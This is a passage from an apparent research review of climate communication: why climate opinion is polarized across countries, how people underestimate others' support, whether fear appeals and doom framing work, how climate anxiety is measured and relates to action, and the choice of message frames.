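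Organized denial is harder to assess, because nobody has measured it consistently across countries. Hornsey argues that conservatism alone doesn't make people reject science, and points to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments restricted them despite some resistance from industry, and no broad movement of conservative skeptics appeared. But substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, so cost could explain this just as well. The European surveys that McCright and colleagues analyzed are a better test, because they came before an increase in organized denial campaigns. They already showed a left–right divide in Western Europe, so a modest divide can apparently develop without an intense campaign. Exposure to American arguments isn't enough to create a large divide either. People in Britain, Ireland and New Zealand can read those arguments without translation,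 but the correlations in these countries were only 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13.

Media ownership is a largely untested explanation, since none of the cross-national studies above measured it. Critics often blame the Murdoch family in particular, whose companies have owned major news outlets in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Climate opinion is more divided in the United States and Australia than in the United Kingdom, however, and Canada has a 40-point gap without a comparable Murdoch presence.

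What people currently pay for climate policy doesn't seem to explain why some countries are more divided than others. The Loop's *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase* describes a study in which right-leaning participants became less supportive of climate policies as the personal cost rose, while left-leaning participants did not. That result suggests the gap between left and right should be widest where people already pay the most, but across countries the pattern is nearly the reverse. Sweden has one of the world's highest carbon taxes and a 21-point gap, while the United States has no national carbon tax and the largest gap of all. Americans might be reacting to costs they expect, but that explanation depends on what politicians and the media have told them to expect.

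Party leaders may help explain divisions over climate change in countries besides the United States. Brack, Kotz and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, surveyed 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries, including Australia, Germany and Norway. Politicians were much more divided than citizens, and right-leaning politicians were less convinced of human-caused climate change than their own voters. This pattern is consistent with leaders polarizing voters, but also with politics attracting people with stronger views, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two.

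Free-market beliefs explain less of the difference between countries than American research might suggest. Caldwell and colleagues found that in the United States, Canada and Spain, views on the danger of climate change aligned with economic views about as fast as with party. In most other countries where the parties divided, they aligned with economic views more slowly than with party. The United States also has high emissions, two dominant parties, partisan media and a long history of organized denial, so researchers cannot tell from the American case alone which of these matters.

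### Underestimating how many others care

Public support can have little effect even where opinion is not polarized. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, and 89% said their government should do more. On average, people guessed that 43 out of 100 of their fellow citizens would give 1%. The average guess was too low in every country.

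Many people will contribute to a shared goal only if they expect others to. In a town of 100 households, for example, 69 might be willing to help pay for a flood wall if they thought at least half the town would join in. If each believes that only 43 would, nobody pays, and everyone takes the empty fund as proof that their neighbors don't care. The wall goes unfunded even if no household opposes it.

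The true misperception may be smaller than 26 points, because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, and people who guessed 43% may have been thinking about who would really pay. In a separate American sample, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no. The answer is therefore informative, but it doesn't show that 69% of people would pay every month.

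A newer survey found a different pattern in where people misjudge each other's views. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026), Gallup asked people in 140 countries whether climate change is a very serious threat to their country, a somewhat serious threat or no threat at all, and to guess how most other people there see it.

| | Say it is a very serious threat | Think most people say so | Difference |
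|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 10% | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 53% | 15% | 38 |
| Germany | 63% | 29% | 34 |
| India | 33% | 31% | 2 |
| China | 23% | 29% | −6 |

The foundation concludes that the problem is mainly one of rich countries, but in the earlier survey the gap tended to be smaller in richer countries. Asking people their own view is also not equivalent to asking what most people think. Suppose 45% of a country say "very serious", 35% say "somewhat serious", and everyone knows these figures. They could all reasonably answer that most people think "somewhat serious", because fewer than half chose the stronger answer. The poll would record 45% against 0%, although nobody had misjudged anyone. This could explain much of the American and British differences, since 51% and 53% are bare majorities. It can't explain the German difference, because 63% is a clear majority and most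 Germans failed to recognize it. India's small difference is misleading too, because only a third of Indians call the threat very serious, so the 31% who think most Indians do are wrong.

Telling people the true level of support might help, but it is uncertain how much. In the 125-country survey, each additional percentage point of perceived support was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing to give. If that relationship were entirely causal, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But some of the correlation must come from people assuming that others think as they do, so the real gain would probably be smaller. In the 27-country test of the consensus message, correcting people's estimates of what scientists think had no detectable effect on their support for public action. Lloyd's Register Foundation says that correcting beliefs about fellow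 citizens increases policy support in the short term, but that researchers have not adequately tested how long any change in behavior lasts.

Politicians can also underestimate public support for climate action. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, asked 1,599 serving German politicians how many citizens would accept climate taxes and laws or give 1% of their income. Politicians across parties guessed too low, and by more than ordinary Germans did. Even a parliament whose members all want a carbon tax could delay it if they wrongly believe their voters would punish them for it.

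## Do frightening messages move people or put them off?

Most people accept that the climate is changing and say their governments should do more, so campaigners often see their task as turning agreement into action. Writers and researchers have argued for years about whether frightening people helps, partly because they use the word "alarm" for quite different messages.

When engineers report that a city's once-a-century floods may soon come every twenty years, they are describing a severe risk. Their report may frighten readers, but its purpose is to inform them. A fear appeal describes a threat in order to motivate a response, like a leaflet with a picture of a flooded basement and instructions for protecting a home from floods. Doom framing presents a risk mainly as catastrophe, with little or nothing about remedies, like a magazine article about the city flooding that never mentions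 flood defenses. A writer can also use doom framing as a fear appeal, hoping that frightened readers will work out for themselves what to do.

### The case for alarm and the case against it

In 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a magazine article about the worst that warming could do, which he expanded into a book in 2019. He argued that even well-informed readers were not alarmed enough, and that complacency was a bigger political problem than fatalism. On this view, alarm is accurate because people who hear only the most likely forecast don't know what they are risking, just as a homeowner who plans only for the most likely year would never buy fire insurance. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told political and business leaders at Davos in 2019 that she wanted them to panic and to act as if their house were on fire.

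*Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action* (2022) cites work by Hornsey and Fielding in which optimistic messages made people more complacent and less motivated to act.

Michael Mann, a climate scientist, objected that the 2017 article exaggerated, for example about how soon methane escaping from frozen ground could speed up warming. Exaggeration gives opponents an easy error to expose. Mann has also warned that "doomerism" can demoralize the public. If every bit of further warming does more damage, it is never too late to prevent some of that damage. People who think the cause is lost have as little reason to support a carbon tax as people who think warming is a hoax.

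O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) provided early evidence for the view that frightening messages put people off. In their interviews and focus groups, frightening and shocking portrayals of climate change were associated with a sense that it was distant in time and place. The study recorded how people talk about such images, but it had no randomized control group, so it can't show what effect the images had.

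Whether messages of doom exaggerate climate risk is a question for climate scientists. Persuasion experiments can't settle it, because an exaggerated warning might move people and an accurate one might put them off.

### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes persuade people and sometimes fail to. It has become one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals.

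According to the model, people first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Those who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger by acting, and the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated or resenting whoever sent it.

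Two versions of a hypothetical leaflet warn that heavier rain will probably push sewage into the basements on a certain street within ten years. Only one of them adds advice.

| Step | Warning only | Warning with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal of threat | "It would be awful, and it could well happen here" | The same |
| Appraisal of efficacy | "I don't know of anything that would stop it" | "A one-way valve would keep the sewage out, and a plumber can fit one in a day" |
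| Response | The resident throws the leaflet away and decides that the city always exaggerates | The resident calls a plumber |

A more frightening photograph should therefore produce more denial in the first case and sell more valves in the second. To test this, researchers have to measure or vary efficacy. Otherwise they could explain any failed message afterwards by saying its readers must have felt helpless.

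### What health campaigns can and can't tell climate campaigners

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average *d* of 0.29. At that size, the average person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

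The researchers found that efficacy statements, which tell people they can protect themselves, make fear appeals more effective. For example, in an antismoking study by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect on the intentions of 277 people who saw a message low in efficacy (*d* = −0.01) but a large effect on those of 278 who saw one high in efficacy (0.81). The meta-analysis did not support the stronger claim that fear appeals backfire without efficacy statements, or the old idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

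This is strong evidence against the belief that fear generally backfires, but the average may overstate how well fear appeals work. Participants were 23 years old on average and about two-thirds were female, and fear appeals worked better on audiences with more women. Most samples also had data on only one kind of outcome, often intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behavior found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

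Most of this research concerns personal health. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work* describes an earlier version of the meta-analysis, which covered topics such as dental hygiene, HIV, smoking and drugs. In the final version, two papers by Meijnders and colleagues on the risks of carbon dioxide contributed only 188 participants.

The difference in subject is important because it affects response efficacy, which is how well the recommended action works against the threat. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit, and a homeowner who buys a valve to stop flooding protects their own basement. But a household that stops burning gas does almost nothing to reduce the rain on its own street. An honest communicator can only say that the action works if enough other people join in, so readers have to believe in collective efficacy as well as their own. The same difficulty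 would apply to a warning about extinction from AI, which no reader can prevent alone.

The health findings may apply better to some climate requests than to others. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for actions people take once than for actions they must repeat, so fear might be better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to change their diet for good. The kind of request also affects whether people feel pressured. In *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, people felt their freedom was more threatened by appeals to change individual behavior than by appeals for policy, whether the message was more or less frightening.

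### Testing fear on climate change

The best-known evidence that dire climate messages backfire comes from two small experiments by Feinberg and Willer (2011). They reasoned that a message about innocent people suffering would contradict the belief that the world is just, so people who hold this belief might protect it by doubting the message. In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. Among strong believers in a just world, the disaster ending produced more skepticism. The second, with only 45 participants, first strengthened or weakened their belief in a just world.

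Later experiments have not shown that frightening messages make people in general more skeptical. In *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective*, De Graaf, Bal and colleagues (2024) compared high-threat and low-threat messages in samples of 154 and 368 people. They found no difference in skepticism, avoidance, reactance, intentions or acceptance of policies. These results don't rule out Feinberg and Willer's narrower claim about people who believe strongly in a just world, but that claim needs more evidence than the original samples of 97 and 45 people provide.

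De Graaf and colleagues' results are also compatible with small effects in either direction. If half of the larger sample saw each message, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.29, the average in the health research, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1.

In *Can you picture it*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) compared fear and hope by assigning 378 Americans to read about a dark climate future, a future in which humanity succeeds, both in that order, or an unrelated topic. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

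| | Dark future | Positive future | Both | Unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.88 | 2.07 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| Hope | 2.52 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Arguing against the message | 3.09 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2.86 |
| Intention to act | 4.20 | 3.78 | 3.68 | 3.65 |

The dark future produced the highest intentions, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The positive future did not raise hope significantly compared with reading about something else, and people argued against it more. Combining the two futures did not help, which casts some doubt on the common advice to follow bad news with good. But describing success is not the same as giving readers an action they can take, so this was not a full test of Witte's recipe.

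The researchers had asked beforehand whether participants thought society could act together on the climate. The estimated indirect effect of the dark future on intentions, through fear, was 0.25 points among people with low confidence that it could and 0.90 among people with high confidence. This fits Witte's model, but like most mediation results, it doesn't establish that fear changed people's intentions, because those who already planned to act may have been easier to frighten.

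*Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026) addresses that weakness. In eight experiments with 819 people, mostly Austrian students, reading about the devastating effects of climate change increased negative feelings but not intentions to behave more sustainably. Six of the eight datasets were previously unpublished, so journals' preference for positive results had little effect on the collection. In another experiment, the researchers told some of the 135 participants to intensify their feelings and others to suppress them. Intensifying them made people feel worse without significantly raising their intentions. The sample was small, but the result suggests that fear may accompany the wish to act without causing it.

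### When people have to do something

Experiments that measure real actions have produced conflicting results about which tone works better. In the Canadian experiment in *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action*, supporters of environmental groups could send a letter to their member of parliament. Of those who read about wildfires, heatwaves and a "code red for humanity", 46% sent it, compared with 59% of those who read about people working together. The two groups had been equally likely to say they would send it.

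This is one of the few results about behavior, but the sample was only 308 people, split among three groups, one of which saw no message. The two texts also differed in more than tone, since the positive one praised collective action just before asking readers to take part in it. Differences in worry and hope did not explain the result, except that worry seemed to encourage the most radical activists.

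The same paper describes two sets of experiments with emails from campaign groups. Levine and Kline (2019) found in three experiments that a positive email led more people to sign a petition or join the organization. Michelson and DeMora (2021) found in five experiments that a negative email got more signatures from an environmental group's supporters. Perhaps committed people respond better to bad news, but the Canadians were also committed.

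Another possibility is that people had grown tired of alarm by late 2021, when the Canadian experiment took place. *Fanning the flames or burning out* tested repeated exposure and found that participants' fear did not fade over three days of threatening news stories. A second experiment lasted seven days, and BIV's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you* reports that such news may also prompt people to consider what society can do. But critics expect fatigue to develop over years rather than a week, and lasting distress may affect people differently from a few headlines.

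### The same text in 63 countries

In the largest test of doom framing, the experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, one of the 11 interventions was designed to provoke negative emotions. Participants rated their feelings about climate change, read an illustrated text about its consequences, and rated their feelings again. Part of the text closely follows the opening of Wallace-Wells's 2017 article, including its warning that readers were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

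The effects depended on the outcome and, for policy support, on what people already believed.

| Outcome | Average effect | Effect among climate skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Support for climate policy | No clear change | Fell |
| Willingness to share information | Rose by 12.1 percentage points | Rose |
| Trees planted | Fell | Fell |

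Policy support fell among both skeptics and people in the middle of the belief scale. The researchers had not measured belief before the intervention, so they estimated it with a statistical model, and the sample included few skeptics. The drop among skeptics is therefore less certain than the average effects, but it is still a serious warning against trying to frighten them into backing a carbon tax.

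The same text made skeptics more willing to share climate information and less willing to support climate policy. The information they agreed to share was a tip about eating less meat and dairy, while the policy questions included new taxes. Someone who dislikes government intervention could easily accept the first and reject the second. The tip was not frightening, so the appeal of gloomy posts can't explain the increase in sharing. However, the sharing measure recorded only what people said they would post, and it excluded the third of participants who didn't use social media.

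Members of the research team conclude in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* that Wallace-Wells and Mann were both right, because doom messages lead people to spread the word but discourage effort. The claim about effort is less certain than the claim about spreading the word. They suggest that the scale of the crisis may make planting a tree seem futile, but writing a letter to a future generation also reduced planting, and that exercise asks people to describe the good they have done. Both were among the slower interventions, so tiredness could explain the drop as well as despair could. Even after the adjustment for time, however, the doom text did not increase planting.

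### Hope that action will work and hope that nothing is wrong

Hope is the usual alternative if fear is unreliable. *Hopium or empowering hope* (2023), a meta-analysis of 46 studies, examined whether hopeful people engage more with climate change and whether hopeful messages increase engagement. Engagement included actions, intentions, policy support and seeking information.

The link between hope and engagement depended on what people were hopeful about. Hope about taking action, alone or with others, had a correlation of 0.40 with engagement, while hope based on the belief that climate change isn't serious, or will solve itself, had a correlation of −0.40. A survey that only asks people whether they feel hopeful would mix the two, and hope about climate change in general had a correlation of just 0.13 with engagement.

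These correlations can't show that hope causes action, because every purely correlational study in the analysis questioned people only once. Joining a campaign may just as easily make people hopeful. The experiments found much smaller effects of hope on action.

| Type of hopeful intervention | Number tested | Effect on engagement (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 33 | 0.08 |
| Society can solve the problem | 12 | 0.05 |
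| The reader can make a difference | 2 | 0.18 |
| Training program or simulation | 2 | 0.49 |

The overall effect was barely significant, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.17. The message that society can solve the problem, which most people would call hopeful, had no significant effect. The large effect in the last row also calls for caution, because the two studies behind it appear to be the only ones in the analysis that compared participants with their earlier selves rather than with a control group.

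Once the researchers excluded one outlier, messages that raised hope more did not reliably raise engagement more. Hope may therefore be a by-product of messages that work for another reason, such as convincing people that their own contribution counts. The American megastudy of climate advocacy is consistent with this, since its most consistently effective message seemed to work mainly by raising people's sense of efficacy.

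### Which outcomes the evidence concerns

The strongest evidence that alarming messages work concerns sharing information, and attitudes and intentions about personal health. It doesn't show that doom framing wins support for climate policy. The best evidence for Mann's side concerns policy support among people who doubt climate change. There is also some evidence on effort, from the Canadian letters and, less convincingly, the trees. None of this shows that frightening messages generally make people deny the problem or give up.

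None of these experiments tests what Thunberg was attempting. She was speaking to leaders who could change policy, and she was the face of a movement that frightened young people could join. A participant in an experiment reads a few alarming paragraphs alone and then answers a questionnaire, without the power to change policy or the company of a movement.

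## Climate anxiety and its relation to action

Some people feel distressed about the climate for months or years. Researchers call this climate anxiety, a term they use for everything from ordinary worry to distress that disrupts daily life. Some researchers think it spurs people to act, while others think it can paralyze them. Researchers also use the words for particular feelings inconsistently, so the table defines each one.

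| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Repeated thoughts about something bad that might happen | A father often wonders whether summers will become too hot for his children to play outside |
| Fear | Alarm at a danger that seems close | A woman sees a wildfire on the next hill |
| Dread | A heavy expectation of something terrible that seems sure to come | A farmer feels sick every spring at the thought of another drought |
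| Anxiety that impairs daily life | Distress that interferes with sleep, work or relationships | A student lies awake thinking about rising seas and can't finish her coursework |
| Despair | Loss of hope that anything can help | A campaigner quits because he thinks the cause is lost |

In Dunne's *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (2025), the psychologist Clara Kühner calls climate anxiety "a normal healthy reaction to an actual threat", but adds that people do need mental-health support if it affects their sleep or daily functioning.

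### Measuring climate anxiety

In *Development and validation of a measure of climate change anxiety*, Clayton and Karazsia (2020) tried to separate worry from impairment. Their scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (never true of them) to 5 (almost always true). Eight are about thoughts and emotions, such as "I find myself crying because of climate change", and five are about work and social life, such as "My friends say I think about climate change too much". A person's score is the average of their ratings.

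An average can hide severe symptoms. Someone who often has trouble sleeping and concentrating (two ratings of 4) but answers "never" to the other 11 statements would score (2 × 4 + 11 × 1) / 13 ≈ 1.5, close to the bottom of the scale. But a newspaper columnist could gain points for "I write down my thoughts about climate change and analyze them" without feeling any distress.

None of the 13 statements mentions feeling anxious, nervous or afraid. A person who is tense about the climate every day but sleeps well and meets every deadline could get the lowest possible score. The alternative scale in *Validation of the Hogg Climate Anxiety Scale*, by Hogg, Stanley and O'Brien, also covers anxious feelings and anxiety about one's own impact on the climate. Charles Ogunbode, a psychologist at the University of Nottingham, told Dunne that the concept of climate anxiety is centered on the West. He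 cited research that found anger and grief to be more prominent in Turkey, and a kind of helpless pessimism among young people in three African countries.

In *A Psychometric Evaluation of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale*, Feather and Williams found some support for the scale's validity among 401 Australians and New Zealanders. In Clayton and Karazsia's samples, however, impairment scores correlated with general anxiety and depression at 0.47 to 0.60, so some high scorers may be anxious about most things.

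### How common it is

The best-known figures come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of the respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives.

Many of the other results come from two lists. One began "Does climate change make you feel any of the following?" and named 14 emotions, 12 of them negative. Of the respondents, 67% said they felt afraid, 62% anxious and 44% despair. The other list began "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" and gave seven negative thoughts. Of the respondents, 75% agreed that the future is frightening, 56% that humanity is doomed and 39% that they were hesitant to have children.

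Participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", so brief anxiety after a documentary counted the same as months of lost sleep. Some people also tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks, but that can't explain all the "yes" answers, because only 31% said climate change made them feel optimistic and only 29% said it made them feel indifferent.

The participants belonged to online panels, whose members sign up and earn points for completing surveys. They didn't know the topic in advance, which should have kept the survey from attracting mainly people who care about the climate. But of the 15,543 people who started the survey, only 10,000 completed it, and some may have left once they saw the topic. The panels also excluded anyone without internet access. The share who reported an effect on their daily lives ranged from 26% in the United States to 74% in India and the Philippines.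 Since every country counted equally, the overall figure doesn't represent the world's young people.

Newer surveys of adults give lower figures. In 2025, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication asked Americans which emotions they felt about global warming. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the same program and George Mason University, used a nationally representative sample of 1,068. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) asked 2,087 British adults to respond to six of Clayton and Karazsia's statements in 2022 and 2023, using quotas to match the sample to the population.

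| Who answered | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 16–25, 2021 | Climate change makes them feel anxious | 58% |
| Americans aged 16–25, 2021 | Feelings about it negatively affect daily life | 26% |
| American adults, 2025 | Feel anxious about global warming | 39% |
| American adults, 2026 | Very worried about global warming | 29% |
| British adults, 2022–23 | "High" climate anxiety | 14% |

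Younger people report more climate anxiety, which explains some of the difference, but the measures differ too. Even the British figure of 14% depends on a low threshold, because Wolstenholme and colleagues counted anxiety as high if a person's average answer was above "rarely". Another 37% answered "never" to all six statements. In Clayton and Karazsia's first two samples, of about 200 Americans each, 26% to 27% scored above "sometimes", a stricter threshold, on the statements about work and social life. Those participants did small paid tasks online, and about half were aged 25 to 34, so they are a poor guide to the general public.

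Wording also affects answers about having children. In 2021, 36% of the young Americans surveyed said climate change made them hesitant to have children. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, 26% of adults under 30 said it had caused them to reconsider decisions about having children.

### Do anxious people act more?

People with more climate anxiety tend to do somewhat more about the climate. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies with 34,206 participants and found a correlation of 0.24, so anxiety accounts for about 6% of the variation in behavior. The correlation was 0.36 for public action such as activism and 0.22 for private action such as saving energy.

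Results varied widely around these averages. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some settings anxious people may act less than others. *The relationship between climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behavior in adolescents* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,851 Chinese students, is among the studies that the meta-analysis lists as having a negative association.

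A 32-country survey by Ogunbode and colleagues (2022), which Wolstenholme and colleagues cite, found that climate anxiety was associated with pro-environmental behavior in about three-quarters of the countries but with activism in only 12. It was associated with lower wellbeing in 31. The survey averaged fewer than 400 participants per country (12,246 in total), so it could easily have missed weak links with activism, especially where few people protest.

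In Britain, Wolstenholme and colleagues found a clear link between climate anxiety and intended action, even after adjusting for how concerned people were. On a five-point scale of how likely they were to take part in activism over the next year, people with high anxiety scored 1.23 points above people with none. The difference was 0.75 for private actions, such as following a vegan diet. These figures are only people's predictions of their own behavior. The "high" group also included many people with fairly mild symptoms, so the result can't show whether severe anxiety paralyzes people.

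Clayton and Karazsia found no correlation between impairment and action in either of their first two samples. Negative emotions such as sadness and fear did correlate with action, at 0.35 and 0.23. The conflict with the British results may arise because Clayton and Karazsia asked about easy habits such as recycling and turning off lights. Wolstenholme and colleagues suggest that anxious people may prefer more demanding actions because these do more to reduce emissions.

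Some studies may also build action into their measure of anxiety. Clayton and Karazsia's questionnaire includes statements about behavior, such as "I recycle", which they leave out of the anxiety score. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* treats them as one of four dimensions of climate anxiety. In that analysis, the behavioral dimension predicted climate action, naturally enough, since its statements are already about actions such as recycling. The distress dimensions had weaker and less consistent links to action.

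### Emotional reactions in 63 countries

*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* examines the 5,167 people in the 63-country experiment who read its text about climate catastrophe. Their anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose. Those who felt these emotions more strongly afterwards also scored higher on belief, policy support, sharing and tree planting. Indifference predicted lower scores and was a stronger predictor than helplessness.

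This text reduced tree planting in the randomized comparison, even though readers who were more upset tended to plant more trees. Both results can be true if the readers who became most upset already cared most. The text could also have encouraged planting by upsetting people and discouraged it by tiring them. The correlation can't show which explanation is right.

A 2026 analysis of 418 British participants in the same experiment separated fear from dread. At the end of the survey, participants rated how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100. Ten extra points of fear was associated with about 11 points more support for climate policy, on a scale from 0 to 900, while ten extra points of dread was associated with about 14 points less. Neither emotion predicted how many trees people planted.

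The researchers suggest that dread is a more intense fear that reduces motivation. However, they calculated each figure with the other emotions held constant, so it describes people who feel more fear but no more dread, or the reverse. Someone who scored ten points higher on both would differ by only 3 points out of 900. With ten emotions and three outcomes, one or two of the 30 results could be significant by chance. Participants had also read one of several messages and answered the policy questions before rating their emotions. The distinction between fear and dread is worth testing in an experiment, but it is too uncertain to guide a campaign.

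### Why a correlation can't settle it

Concern about the climate could cause both distress and activism. Suppose that 1,000 people are very concerned and 1,000 are not. Half of the concerned group are anxious, compared with a tenth of the others. Anxiety has no effect on marching. Whether or not they are anxious, 40% of the concerned group march and 10% of the unconcerned group do.

| | Anxious | Not anxious |
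|---|---|---|
| Concerned people who march | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Unconcerned people who march | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Everyone who marches | 210 of 600 (35%) | 290 of 1,400 (21%) |

If concern about climate change makes people both more anxious and more likely to march, a survey would find that anxious people are more likely to march, even if relieving their anxiety wouldn't keep anyone at home. Wolstenholme and colleagues adjusted for concern to avoid this problem, but they measured it with only four questions. If anxiety also reflects concern that those questions didn't capture, the adjustment is incomplete.

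Activism can also change how anxious people are. Marching with others may bring comfort, and Wolstenholme and colleagues cite research that links collective action to lower climate anxiety. But activists spend more time reading about disasters and may watch their campaigns fail. If activism relieves anxiety, a survey will understate how much anxiety motivates people, because some of the people who acted out of anxiety will have calmed down. If activism increases anxiety, the survey will overstate anxiety's effect.

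Studies that follow people over time help to show whether climate anxiety or action came first, but they supplied only 7 of the 60 results in the 2026 meta-analysis. Experiments that briefly made people feel worse about the climate have not reliably increased their intentions to act, although a few minutes of distress may affect people differently than a year of it. A better test might be to offer therapy to a randomly chosen half of a group of people with severe climate anxiety and record how much each half does for the climate over the following year.

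### Where the distress comes from

If frightening messages cause lasting distress, communicators have a reason to avoid them even when they persuade. Kühner's meta-analysis of 94 studies and about 170,000 people found more climate anxiety among people who regularly encounter information about climate change. Dunne gives climate scientists, journalists and teachers as examples. But people may look for this information, or choose these jobs, because they already worry.

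Experiments show that a bleak text can upset people for a few minutes, but not that it impairs their lives. Clayton and Karazsia randomly assigned 217 Americans to read either a paragraph about clean energy and growing public action or one about famine, war and powerlessness. The bleak paragraph did not increase reported problems with work or social life. Its readers scored lower than readers of the hopeful one (1.67 against 1.97) on statements about thoughts and emotions, such as how often they had nightmares, perhaps because it made them want to avoid the subject. Reading a paragraph can't change how often someone has had nightmares, so the scores must partly reflect mood or chance.

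Worry can also persist without much news coverage. The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least monthly has fallen from a peak of 57% to 39%, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Yet 29% were very worried in April 2026, the same as in December 2018.

Direct experience of climate change is a plausible cause of climate anxiety. In Clayton and Karazsia's first two samples, people who said climate change had affected them or someone they knew reported more impairment, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. Among the richer countries in Hickman and colleagues' survey, worry was highest in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires. But anxious people may be more likely to blame a flood on climate change, and countries differ in many ways other than their exposure to extreme weather.

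Hickman and colleagues argue that government failure contributes to young people's distress. Feeling betrayed by governments correlated with worry (0.43) and with effects on daily life (0.25). However, their measure of betrayal asked whether governments' responses made people feel afraid, angry or anguished, so it partly measured distress. When asked about what governments were doing, people who reported effects on their daily lives were slightly less critical (−0.10), and they also felt more reassured by governments (0.21).

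Differences between countries may explain this. In India, half of participants said governments could be trusted on climate change, compared with 21% in the United States, and 74% reported effects on their daily lives, compared with 26%. Government failure may still distress people within each country, but these correlations don't establish this.

Hill Harding (2025) analyzed what 823 students said they had to cope with, including climate information, injustice and environmental loss. These are hard to separate because a student may learn from one news story that a flood has destroyed her grandparents' village and that officials ignored the warnings.

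## Does the choice of frame matter?

A report on a flood can begin with the people the flood made ill, the cost of repairs or the damage to a national landmark. A message's frame is the aspect of the issue that it puts first. Many campaigners have hoped that better frames would win over people, especially conservatives, who had not been persuaded by facts and warnings.

Changing a frame is different from changing the facts. Suppose two leaflets both say that closing a coal plant will prevent 40 hospital admissions a year and create 200 jobs, but one opens with the patients and the other with the jobs. If the first wins more support, the difference must come from the emphasis. But if only the first leaflet mentions the patients, its readers also learn a reason to close the plant that the other readers don't. Most experiments on climate frames vary the facts in this way, so they test emphasis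 and information together.

### The main climate frames

In 2008, Maibach, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz advised communicators to match the frame to each audience's values. The economic example below comes from one of their sample sentences, as quoted in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016). The other examples come from messages that Goldwert and colleagues tested in their American megastudy.

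| Frame | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Public health | "Climate change is the biggest global health threat of the 21st century" |
| Economic benefit | "This is an excellent way to save money" |
| Moral purity | "The warming is spoiling the purity of our national parks" |
| Patriotism | "It is patriotic to conserve the country's natural resources" |
| Existing way of life | "Being pro-environmental allows us to protect and preserve the American way of life" |

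The last two sentences belong to a single message, which presents climate change as the threat to the existing order and cutting emissions as a way to preserve it. The message is based on the idea that people who value the existing order resist changes that seem to threaten it.

A frame can persuade people of the benefit it describes without changing their broader views on climate change. McCright and colleagues gave 1,591 Americans invented news articles, some of which included about 300 words on why cutting emissions would help the economy, national security or public health, or help care for God's creation. Readers of the economic version rated the effect of emission cuts on the economy 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale than readers of a basic article. The security version had a similar effect on views about security (1.00 point), and the health version had a smaller effect on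 views about health (0.36). The religious version had no significant effect by itself, even among Christians. The researchers also measured four broader climate opinions, such as belief in human-caused climate change. The only improvement was that the economic frame increased support for cutting emissions.

### The reasoning behind moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values that the audience already holds. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) builds on research that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm and care, fairness, loyalty, authority, and purity. American liberals tend to care more than conservatives about harm and care and about fairness, and less about the other three. If environmentalists talk mainly about harm, conservatives rarely hear an environmental argument that appeals to their own morals.

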